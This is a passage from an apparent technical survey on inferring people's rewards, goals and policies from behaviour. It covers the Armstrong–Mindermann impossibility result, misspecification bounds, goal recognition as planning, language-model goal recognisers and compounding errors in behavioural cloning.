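Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has to infer both the reward and the behaviour model. They call the behaviour model a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $p(R)$. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy $\pi$. The observer can then predict every action and would learn nothing by watching longer, but still has to find the pair $(p, R)$, with $p(R) = \pi$, that describes the person.

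Every reward function $R$ belongs to some planner-reward pair that produces the policy $\pi$, because a planner $p$ that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives gives $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and they spend most of their paper examining whether some sensible preference among the pairs would pick out the right one.

Suppose the person in the house always goes right from the hall, into the study. The table lists five pairs that fit this behaviour perfectly, and shows what a machine in the hall would do if it accepted each pair's reward and maximised it competently.

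| Planner | Reward | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2 in the study, 0 elsewhere | right |
| Indifferent: follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | either |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | right |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | left |
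| Reversed perfect: gets as little reward as possible | −2 in the study, 0 elsewhere | left |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. The greedy pair's reward is the same as the centroid that Lazzati and Metelli derive for a perfect planner, and a machine that maximises this reward imitates the person. The last pair is the reverse of the first. Any pair $(p, R)$ can be reversed to give $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ treats each reward as if it were its negative.

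Locking doors doesn't help the observer here, because someone who minimises $-R$ acts exactly like someone who maximises $R$ in every house, whichever doors are locked.

A machine that chooses the wrong pair can lose a lot of reward. Regret is the reward it loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. If the machine chooses once between two rooms with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, from entering a room worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin limits its worst expected loss to 1, the lowest limit it can guarantee. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, observing that behaviour can't rule out the one under which the machine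 does worst. The theorem covers only the worst case, and working out an expected loss would require a prior over planners and rewards.

### Preferring simple explanations

The usual response to a theorem like this is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short instruction to apply the planner to the reward produces the policy from any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Another short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and do this", turns the policy into a degenerate pair. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a constant $c$ of the simplest fitting pair in complexity. Reversing a pair also takes a short instruction, so a pair and its reverse differ in complexity by at most $c$.

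Armstrong and Mindermann call their propositions semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language. A language could encode the true planner-reward pair as the single symbol "0" and give every other pair an enormously long encoding. They exclude such languages by requiring that the basic operations, such as negating a reward or applying a planner, have short programs. This requirement seems fair, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

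The size of $c$ also matters because, in the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. A difference of 20 bits, a very short instruction, means odds of about a million to one. The proof shows that the degenerate pairs come within $c$ of the simplest, but not that they are simpler than the true pair. If the shortest program for a person's policy worked by computing the true planner and the true reward, the true pair could be the simplest, perhaps by enough to make it much more probable under the prior.

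Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a pair people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. An endorsed pair has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and seem to have a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one individual, so any decomposition includes choices that aren't in the policy. And nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving preferences from behaviour, despite a long search. These are good reasons to believe the conjecture, but they don't prove it.

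The argument about the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. A program that minimises is about as long as one that maximises, so we have no reason to expect simplicity to favour the true pair over its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting both a program's length and its running time, and argue that the degenerate pairs still do about as well as any other.

### Deciding which choices were mistakes

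People are unlikely to minimise their own reward, but more ordinary cases have the same structure as the reversed pair. Suppose someone takes a biscuit now instead of waiting two steps for a cake. They may like the two equally and see no reason to wait. Or they may like the cake three times as much but discount the future by half at each step, so that the cake counts for only 0.75 of a biscuit. An observer could separate these cases by varying the delay, and might establish that the person does discount by half. But no further choices between biscuits and cakes would show whether the person wants things soon, in which case a helper should bring the biscuit, or is bad at waiting, in which case it should bring the cake.

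Paul Christiano calls the general version of this the easy goal inference problem. The observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to produce any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is "easy" because these assumptions remove all the practical obstacles, but Christiano still considers it wide open.

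Christiano's reason is that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for a model, doesn't help here, because a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, a machine has to discard some of the behaviour, and what it discards depends entirely on the model of errors, which Christiano therefore calls "the main affair". He doubts that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of their goals is any easier than modelling human behaviour completely. A principled search for what the brain optimises would also probably arrive at something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's goals.

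Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough for narrow tasks where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it is for tasks like designing a city or running a company. The theorem is also consistent with the practical successes of IRL, because in those cases someone chose a behaviour model that was about right for the task.

### When a wrong model still gives a usable reward

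Any model of behaviour will be somewhat wrong, so an observer needs to know how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this exactly for an observer with unlimited data. Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the true one, each a function from rewards to policies. The person has reward $R^*$ and behaves according to $g(R^*)$, and the observer infers a reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate count $R_H$ as good enough if it is equivalent to $R^*$, which they define in two ways. The stricter definition requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, and the looser one requires only that they have the same optimal policies.

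Provided that $f$ would give a good enough answer if it were correct, it tolerates a different true model $g$ exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for every } R,$$

where $t$ is some transformation that keeps each reward in its class. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the assumed model says someone with an equivalent reward would. For the stricter standard, Skalse and Abate prove that $t$ can combine only three changes: multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average.

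A wrong $\beta$ passes this test. In the house, the study's reward is 2 higher than the kitchen's, but it comes one step after the choice, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ going right is worth only 1 more than going left. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 2$ goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88% of the time. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ infers that going right is worth 2 more than going left, and so that the study's reward is 4 higher than the kitchen's instead of 2. Doubling a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies. If $\beta$ varies because the person is careful in some states and careless in others, the observer still gets the optimal policies right but may rank the others wrongly.

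An inference that misjudges how short-sighted a person is can fail even the looser standard. Suppose the person who takes the biscuit values the cake at three biscuits but is bad at waiting. An observer who assumes the person plans perfectly with a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the cake is worth at most 1.23 biscuits, and a machine using that conclusion will bring the biscuit. The extreme case is the reversed planner, which corresponds to $t(R) = -R$ and reverses the ranking of policies.

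The condition is exact, but an observer can't check it without knowing how the person really behaves under each reward. It also applies to a single environment, so an error that is harmless there may matter once the dynamics change. And it is binary, since a reward either stays in its class or doesn't. Skalse and Abate later measured how sensitive inference is to a misspecified model of behaviour in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

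Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their observer picks the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions most likely. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and assume that the true model would identify the reward uniquely.

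When actions are continuous, as with steering angles, a small error in the assumed model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model, set of records and tolerance, there is a demonstrator who stays within the tolerance of the model in every state and for every reward, and who is most likely to take exactly the recorded actions. Yet for this demonstrator, the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the recorded actions. Because those are isolated points in a continuum, the change has almost no effect on the demonstrator's divergence from the model, but it completely changes which reward fits the records best. As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, real people are unlikely to have biases that line up with the records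 in this way.

The good news requires both the true and the assumed policy to be strongly log-concave in $\theta$, meaning that the log-probability of each action curves downwards everywhere, by at least some amount $c > 0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ is the true one and $D$ is the KL divergence averaged over the states that the person actually visits. Halving the model's error halves the bound. Roughly, the condition rules out reversals: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks it, but in their experiments, which use simulated biases and some human data, small model errors did not produce large reward errors.

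The bound can be loose for a competent person. For a Boltzmann choice between two options, the curvature with respect to the difference in reward is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of one option. So $c$ is tiny if the possible rewards include some under which the person hardly ever errs. The bound is useful only if $D$ is small. An observer cannot establish this from behaviour alone, because $D$ is a comparison of the model with the person at the person's true reward.

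### What an irrational person reveals

Irrational behaviour can sometimes reveal more about a person's reward than rational behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several kinds of irrationality, such as optimism about chance events, loss aversion and an inability to look more than a few steps ahead, by altering the equation that a perfect planner uses to compute values. The observer knew the kind and degree of irrationality and computed an exact posterior over rewards. In small random environments, every kind except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational person, although many other settings made inference worse.

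A rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. When planning seven steps ahead, the driver merged between two cars under all four rewards, and the observer gained only 0.004 nats of information about the reward out of a possible 1.39. With three steps of planning, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others still merged, and the gain rose to 0.70 nats. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some families of problems, a rational person's policy contains no information about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies it completely.

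All this depends on having the right model. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality but the person had some other bias, inference was often worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their horizon. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the small one. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, usually still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This fits the stability result of Hong and colleagues, since treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy is a large error.

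### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, since their theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they include a view of what counts as roughly rational. Researchers already build one into nearly every method by requiring the $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula to be positive. This excludes the reversed Boltzmann planner, which in a single choice is the same formula with a negative $\beta$.

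Another possible source of evidence is the process that produces the choices. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the winning hand. These two rewards are opposites, but both explain the call. If Alice were a program, anyone could read her code to see which calculation she was doing, provided the variable names meant what they appeared to mean. With a human brain, they would first have to work out what the "variables" are.

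A more practical option is to watch the person on tasks where the reward is known, as Reddy and colleagues do to estimate false beliefs about dynamics. Such tasks rule out all the odd planners in the table. An indifferent planner would behave the same way when the task's reward changed, a greedy one would never give up reward now for more later, and an anti-greedy or reversed one would do badly at the task it had agreed to do. However, the observer has to assume that the person adopted the stated reward and that their biases are the same on tasks where the reward is unknown. Shah and colleagues (2019) concluded that learning biases from behaviour across many tasks is difficult without prior knowledge. Labelled examples of intent rely on similar outside information, and an observer can use them without modelling a planner.

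An observer can also assume that people are competent to within some margin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each of several demonstrators a declared limit on how much reward they lose compared with the best policy. The observer keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Tight enough limits exclude the reversed reward, under which the person would be losing about as much as possible.

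Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees for this method. One holds when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared limit. The other holds when the demonstrators are varied enough that each seriously wrong reward violates at least one limit, even if none of them is nearly optimal. Both require the limits to be correct, so whoever sets them is making, in numerical form, the judgement that Christiano describes. A constant reward satisfies every limit, so the observer needs a further rule to exclude it.

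### People who are still learning or see only a few steps ahead

Two models from 2026 assume a more specific flaw in the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who does not yet know what they like, such as a viewer trying out film genres. Its weakest assumption is that the person is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action is best, but in general nothing more. The proof uses the example of a person who always picks the same film, who would have no regret whether they liked only that film or liked all films equally.

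The observer can do better if the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known $\beta$, using reward estimates that converge to the true rewards. The observer then only needs to count how often the person chooses each option and take logarithms. If the person's total estimation error grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error goes to zero. The effect of early mistakes fades because the model assumes that people eventually learn what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not capture a person whose limitations are permanent.

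*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models such a limitation. The method learns one reward and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward explicitly over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the reward after that. A separate network weights the policies according to the current state. On records of 52 people crossing a simulated road, the method predicted 65% of actions in unseen episodes, compared with 55% for standard adversarial IRL. For 47 people in a highway driving game, the figures were 72% and 63%.

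These gains are in prediction, which Christiano argues cannot identify mistakes. Behavioural cloning, which infers no reward, predicted even better, with 69% and 79%. The new method's rewards were also similar to those from standard adversarial IRL, with average correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86. Modelling limited foresight clearly helps describe how these people acted, but neither result shows that the inferred reward is closer to what they wanted.

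### Goals and policies when the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann state their theorem for rewards, but much of it carries over to goals. In the corridor, an observer whose list contains only a cup and a book has made a strong assumption about what the person can want. The list excludes the zero reward and the reward for whatever the person did, but it doesn't exclude odd planners. With a reversed Boltzmann planner, each step to the right favours the cup as strongly as it used to favour the book, so the 98% probability moves from the book to the cup. With an indifferent planner, the walk provides no evidence and the probabilities stay even. A short list limits the number of wrong answers, but if it has only two items, the wrong one may be exactly what the person didn't want.

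Near-reversal can also have ordinary causes, as with the 90 people who walked right in the corridor although they wanted the cup.

An observer who copies the policy doesn't need to decompose it. All the pairs in the table produce the same policy, so the theorem doesn't prevent the observer from learning it. But the copy repeats whatever the person did, including taking the biscuit when they would rather have had the cake, so Christiano's objection to accurate models applies in full to imitation. A copy may be all that's needed where the person performs well enough, but it has no basis for doing better than they did.

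## Theory of inferring which goal a person is pursuing

An observer who has a list of possible goals and assumes that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently can often identify a person's goal after a few actions. This requires someone to supply the list, and the observer to know what a person with each goal would probably do.

### Plan libraries

Early plan recognisers matched the actions they observed against a plan library, a collection of known ways to achieve each goal. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) cites Kautz and Allen (1986) for this approach. For example, a kitchen library might list filling a kettle as a step in boiling water, and boiling water as a step in making tea and in making pasta. When someone fills a kettle, making tea and making pasta both become candidate goals.

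A plan library covers only the methods that somebody thought to include. If the kettle is broken and the person heats water in a pan, the observer may find no match. People who pursue two goals at once are also a problem, because they combine the steps, perhaps fetching things for both on one trip to the cupboard. To know which combinations work, the observer needs a model of what each action requires and changes. Such a model can also replace the library. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016; written in 2009) shows how to translate standard plan libraries into such models.

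### Goal recognition as planning

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaces the plan library with a planner, a program that finds a low-cost sequence of actions leading to a goal. The observer supplies the starting state, the preconditions, effects and cost of each action, and a list of candidate goals. A goal explains the observations if at least one of its lowest-cost plans contains the observed actions in the order they were observed. Other actions can come in between, so the observer doesn't need to have seen every action.

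Ordinary planners don't take observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner turn them into extra goals. Each observed action gets a marker that becomes true only if the person performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. The observer then compares the best plan for the goal alone with the best plan for the goal and the markers. If the two are equally good, the goal remains a candidate. In one example, where the best plan is the shortest, someone is rearranging six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word has 14 actions. The observer sees the person take T off A, take R off E and pick up T. Only "tray" can still be spelled in 14 actions when the plan has to include those three.

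This test assumes a perfect planner and doesn't rank the goals it accepts. Ramírez and Geffner later gave an example in which an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid by a slightly roundabout path. No optimal plan for any of the six candidate destinations fits the path, so the test rejects all six, including the one the agent reaches.

Their 2010 method gives probabilities instead. For each goal $G$ and observed sequence $O$, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compute $c(G,O)$, the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and $c(G,\neg O)$, the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. A logistic function turns the difference into a likelihood:

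$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = c(G,O) - c(G,\neg O).$$

Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the prior probabilities of the goals. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, two goals might compare like this:

| Goal | Cheapest plan with the observed actions | Cheapest plan without them | $\Delta$ | $P(O \mid G)$ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | −3 | 0.953 | 0.98 |
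| B | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The observed actions save effort for someone who wants A and take extra effort for someone who wants B. As in the corridor, confidence in A depends on $\beta$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the same actions give A a probability of only 0.59.

Comparing $c(G,O)$ with the cost of the lowest-cost plan overall would lose information. Suppose a person can move only horizontally or vertically and first steps up. One possible goal is straight above them, and two others are above and to either side. The step is on a shortest route to all three, so this comparison gives a difference of 0 for each. But every shortest route to the goal straight above starts with that step, whereas a person heading for either of the others could have started sideways. Subtracting the cost of the best plan that starts differently gives −2 for the goal straight above and 0 for the other two,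 which makes their probabilities 0.47 and 0.27 each.

The formula compares only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't, regardless of how many plans of each kind there are. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a likelihood of 0.5, although a person who chose among the four with equal probability would perform them a quarter of the time.

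The method requires two planning runs per goal, and errors in the plan costs the planner computes become errors in the inference. Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on block puzzles where the goal was one of 20 possible words. With an optimal planner, each puzzle took between 20 and 35 minutes on average, and the true word was always among those ranked most likely. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute. With that planner, the method never ranked the true word highest when given a tenth of the actions, and did so in 73% of puzzles when given all of them. The fast planner did much better on five other sets of problems.

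### Bayesian inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), whose experiments compare this kind of inference with people's own judgements, use a probabilistic planner. For each goal $G$, the observer works out a Boltzmann policy $\pi_G$. The probability of a goal after $t$ actions is

$$P(G \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(G) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi_G(a_i \mid s_i).$$

If the observer sees states but not actions, each factor becomes the probability of the observed next state, summed over the actions that could have led to it.

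The corridor example in the first section was a calculation of this kind, and the cost-difference method gives almost the same answer. Every plan for reaching the book includes the two observed steps to the right, so their likelihood is 1 if the person wants the book. If the person wants the cup, going right and then coming back takes 7 steps, compared with 3 for going straight there, so the likelihood is 0.018. The book again gets a probability of 0.98.

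Inverse planning allows actions to have random effects, but as Ramírez and Geffner point out, Baker and colleagues' version needs stored values for every state, action and goal, and a complete record of behaviour. The cost-difference method works with incomplete records and far larger sets of states, but the effects of each action must be predictable with certainty, and both the person and the observer must know the starting state. Updating inverse planning takes little computation once the policies are ready, because the observer only multiplies each goal's current probability by the probability of the new action given that goal, then rescales. The cost-difference method has to run the planner again. GRAIL replaces the planner with imitation learning.

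### Goal inference as restricted IRL

The product in the inverse-planning formula is the likelihood from Bayesian IRL, applied to rewards that pay for reaching a goal. Let $r_G$ be the reward for goal $G$, such as −1 per step until the person gets there. Goal inference is then Bayesian IRL with the prior

$$P(r) = \begin{cases} P(G) & \text{if } r = r_G \text{ for some goal } G \text{ on the list,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

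Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so no amount of behaviour will make the observer infer any other reward. This excludes the zero reward and nearly all of the shaped rewards that fit the behaviour equally well in the house with a kitchen and a study. Two goals remain indistinguishable only if they predict the same behaviour everywhere the observer has watched.

The restriction greatly reduces the evidence needed. In the corridor, each step favoured the book over the cup by a factor of 7.4. If each step favours the true goal over every rival by the same factor, three steps give the true goal, out of 20, a probability above 0.95. Estimating a reward from choice frequencies takes many more observations. The restriction also makes real-time inference practical, because the observer can plan for every goal in advance. Standard Bayesian IRL has to plan again for each new reward it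 considers.

The disadvantage is that goals don't record trade-offs (see the first section). Adding combinations to the list, such as "both the book and the cup", doesn't solve this, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ramírez and Geffner included combinations in a test based on computer intrusions, where a hacker's goal could combine up to three attacks on three servers.

An ordinary list of goals also leaves out side constraints, which are conditions on how the person reaches the goal. Suppose someone who wants the book walks 10 steps instead of 6 to avoid a wet patch of floor. The observer's planner doesn't account for the person's dislike of wet floors. The cup is 10 steps away whichever route the person starts along. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, the first steps along the dry route have a likelihood of 0.018 for the book and 0.5 for the cup, so the observer gives the cup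 a probability of 0.97.

An observer can be confident and wrong, as with the unlisted chair in the corridor, because the probabilities of the listed goals have to add up to one even if none of them fits well. Suppose the observed actions add 4 to the cost of one listed goal and 7 to the cost of the other. Neither goal explains the behaviour well, but the first gets a probability of 0.95. The observer could add a third hypothesis, "none of these", with a fixed likelihood of 0.5 for any behaviour. With equal priors, this hypothesis would get a probability of 0.96. It would help much less with the chair, because the walk also fits the book perfectly, and the book would still have a probability of 0.66.

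### Goals built from parts

An observer can avoid relying on a fixed list of possible goals by assembling the goal from smaller facts. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) infers goals this way from videos of people moving objects in a mock kitchen. A goal is a set of facts that the person wants to make true, such as the bowl being on the stove. Ten possible facts allow 1,023 different goals, but the observer doesn't have to list them because it decides separately whether the person intended each change.

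The difficulty is that people also change things incidentally. Someone may move a cracker box into the storage area because it belongs there, or because it was blocking the bowl's path to the stove. Huang and colleagues compare the two explanations by inverse planning. If the box moves from $s$ to $q$ along path $\xi$, the likelihood of an aim $g$ is

$$P(\xi \mid g) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(-C(\xi) - C^*(q \to g))}{\exp(-C^*(s \to g))},$$

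where $C$ is the cost of a path and $C^*$ is the lowest cost of achieving the aim from a given position. When the final position satisfies both aims, $C^*(q \to g)$ is zero for each, and only the wasted effort matters. Suppose the person moves the box five units, the shortest distance to the storage area, when two would have cleared the path. The move is efficient for storing the box and wastes three units if the aim was to clear the path, so the odds favour storage by $e^3$, about 20 to 1. The method then drops any intended fact that was only a precondition for a later one.

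On a set of 96 videos, this comparison improved the success rate by over 20%, and a robot used the inferred goals to repeat the tasks in a real kitchen. Huang and colleagues assume that demonstrators are trying to make their goals clear, so the method is designed for teaching rather than for watching people do their own work. It still needs a fixed vocabulary of facts.

### Rational Inverse Reasoning

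*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents the goal as a short Python program. The program takes a description of the objects in a scene and returns a task for the robot's planner. The task can include facts to make true, an order for doing so and constraints to respect on the way. For example, "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order" becomes a program that finds the utensils, sorts them by size and requires each to end up upright. The same program produces a different task in a kitchen with different utensils.

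Nobody can list every possible program, so a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposes some after seeing one to three demonstrations. A planner then scores each program by how rational the demonstrations would have been if that program described the person's intent. The model receives the scores and a diagnosis of what went wrong, then proposes revised programs.

The scoring applies the Boltzmann idea twice, first to the person's choice of strategy (which objects to move, and in what order) and then to the exact movements. The planner samples $N$ ways of carrying out each strategy, with costs $c_j$, and combines them into

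$$F = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\beta c_j}\, v_j\right],$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the attempt works and 0 if it fails. A strategy with many cheap ways to succeed has a low $F$, and one that depends on a lucky grasp has a high $F$. The probability of a strategy falls exponentially with $F$. The planner also considers strategies that the demonstrator didn't use, because a detour is evidence of an extra aim only if a more direct route was available.

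The observer must also choose between a loose description of the goal and a strict one. If someone keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster, the demonstration fits both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright". If only 2% of the plausible movements under the loose description keep the mug upright, the demonstration is 50 times as likely under the strict one. Zandonati and colleagues estimate such ratios by adding one requirement at a time. The observer can use these ratios to learn side constraints.

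They tested the method on 35 tasks in a two-dimensional simulation, in which people demonstrated how to rearrange blocks. Their baseline used the same kind of model to write and refine programs, but without the planner's scores. The table gives the share of trials in which the inferred program did the right thing in a new layout:

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
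| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial, with counting or conditions | 3 | 24% | 14% |

The last difference is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. The second is large and suggests that the extra demonstrations helped mainly when the planner could check programs against them.

With a real robot arm, the method found the right program for three of the four longer tasks, whether it saw one demonstration or three. The planned behaviour succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, success after three demonstrations fell to 10%, though it was somewhat higher when the scene description was also left out. These figures exclude failures in physical execution, mostly missed or dropped objects.

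Zandonati and colleagues present the method as an alternative to behavioural cloning, which they say needs hundreds or thousands of demonstrations per task and can fail when the layout changes. They did not run behavioural cloning on these tasks, so the experiments don't measure the method's advantage, though cloning would probably do badly with three demonstrations and unfamiliar objects.

The method replaces the fixed list with programs that the model proposes. It normalises the scores over only those programs, so it can still give a wrong program high probability if the model never proposes the right one. The task language also has no direct way to express how important one aim is relative to another.

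### Language models as goal recognisers

In Rational Inverse Reasoning, the language model proposes goals and the planner evaluates them. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can evaluate goals. Four models received a formal description of a planning problem, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions from a plan, and had to give a probability for each goal. The models had no examples or special training. The problems came from four standard domains, including block stacking and deliveries by truck.

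The comparison method uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that have been observed so far. An answer counts as accurate if the recogniser ranks the true goal highest, alone or tied. Precision also falls as more goals tie, so an answer that names four goals, including the right one, scores a quarter.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Precision, 10% | Accuracy, all actions | Precision, all |
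|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 39.4% | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 27.6% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 14.9% | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 16.4% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 3.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |

GPT-OSS was highly accurate when given few actions, partly because it named more goals, 4.9 on average compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. But when given all the actions, it did about as well as the landmark method. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence, and its explanations often contradicted its scores. Qwen often returned no answer.

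Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how well they combine evidence rather than in their knowledge of the domains. The test doesn't fully separate this ability from the amount of computation used, since GPT-OSS generated roughly ten times as many tokens per problem as GPT-4o. Qwen generated even more, so generating more tokens isn't enough by itself. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's frontier model when they ran the tests, and later models may do better.

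The observed agents in these tests were planning programs, and a recogniser can come to depend on the kind of plan a particular planner tends to produce. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, argue that the standard test sets are all biased in this way. They generated five different plans for each goal and gave a landmark recogniser a tenth of the actions from each. Its precision was 57% when recognising the goal from at least one of the five plans counted as success, but only 13% when all five were required. With half the actions, the figures were 90% and 54%. People also reach the same goal in different ways, so a high score on the standard problems may overstate how well a recogniser would work on people.

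## Theory of copying a person's policy

An observer who copies a person's policy doesn't need to know which planner and reward produced it. Copying is still hard because a copy is never exact, and its errors can lead it into situations that the person never demonstrated.

### Behavioural cloning

For behavioural cloning, the observer collects $N$ pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the person took in it, and looks for the policy with the lowest average loss. A common choice is the log loss:

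$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Under log loss, a policy that gives the person's action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 on that state-action pair, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the average loss is lowest when the policy chooses each action as often as the person does in each state. An alternative, the 0–1 loss, counts wrong predictions.

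Both losses cover only the states that the person visited. Once the clone is in control, its own actions determine which states come next, so it can reach states that the person never visited. This problem dates back to ALVINN, a driving network from 1988. A careful driver stays in the lane, so a recording of careful driving contains no examples of how to get back into it.

### How errors compound

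Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose the task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the person in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the person visits. If the person always does the same thing in the same state, the clone stays on the person's path until its first mistake. The chance of a mistake somewhere along the path is at most $T\epsilon$. After that, the clone may be in states where its low training error guarantees nothing, and in the worst case it pays 1 for every remaining step. If $J$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the person's policy, then

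$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 100. No policy can cost more than that over 100 steps, so the bound rules nothing out. If the clone errs with probability 0.01 at each step and can never recover, a direct calculation gives an expected extra cost of about 37, compared with 1 from multiplying the error rate by the number of steps.

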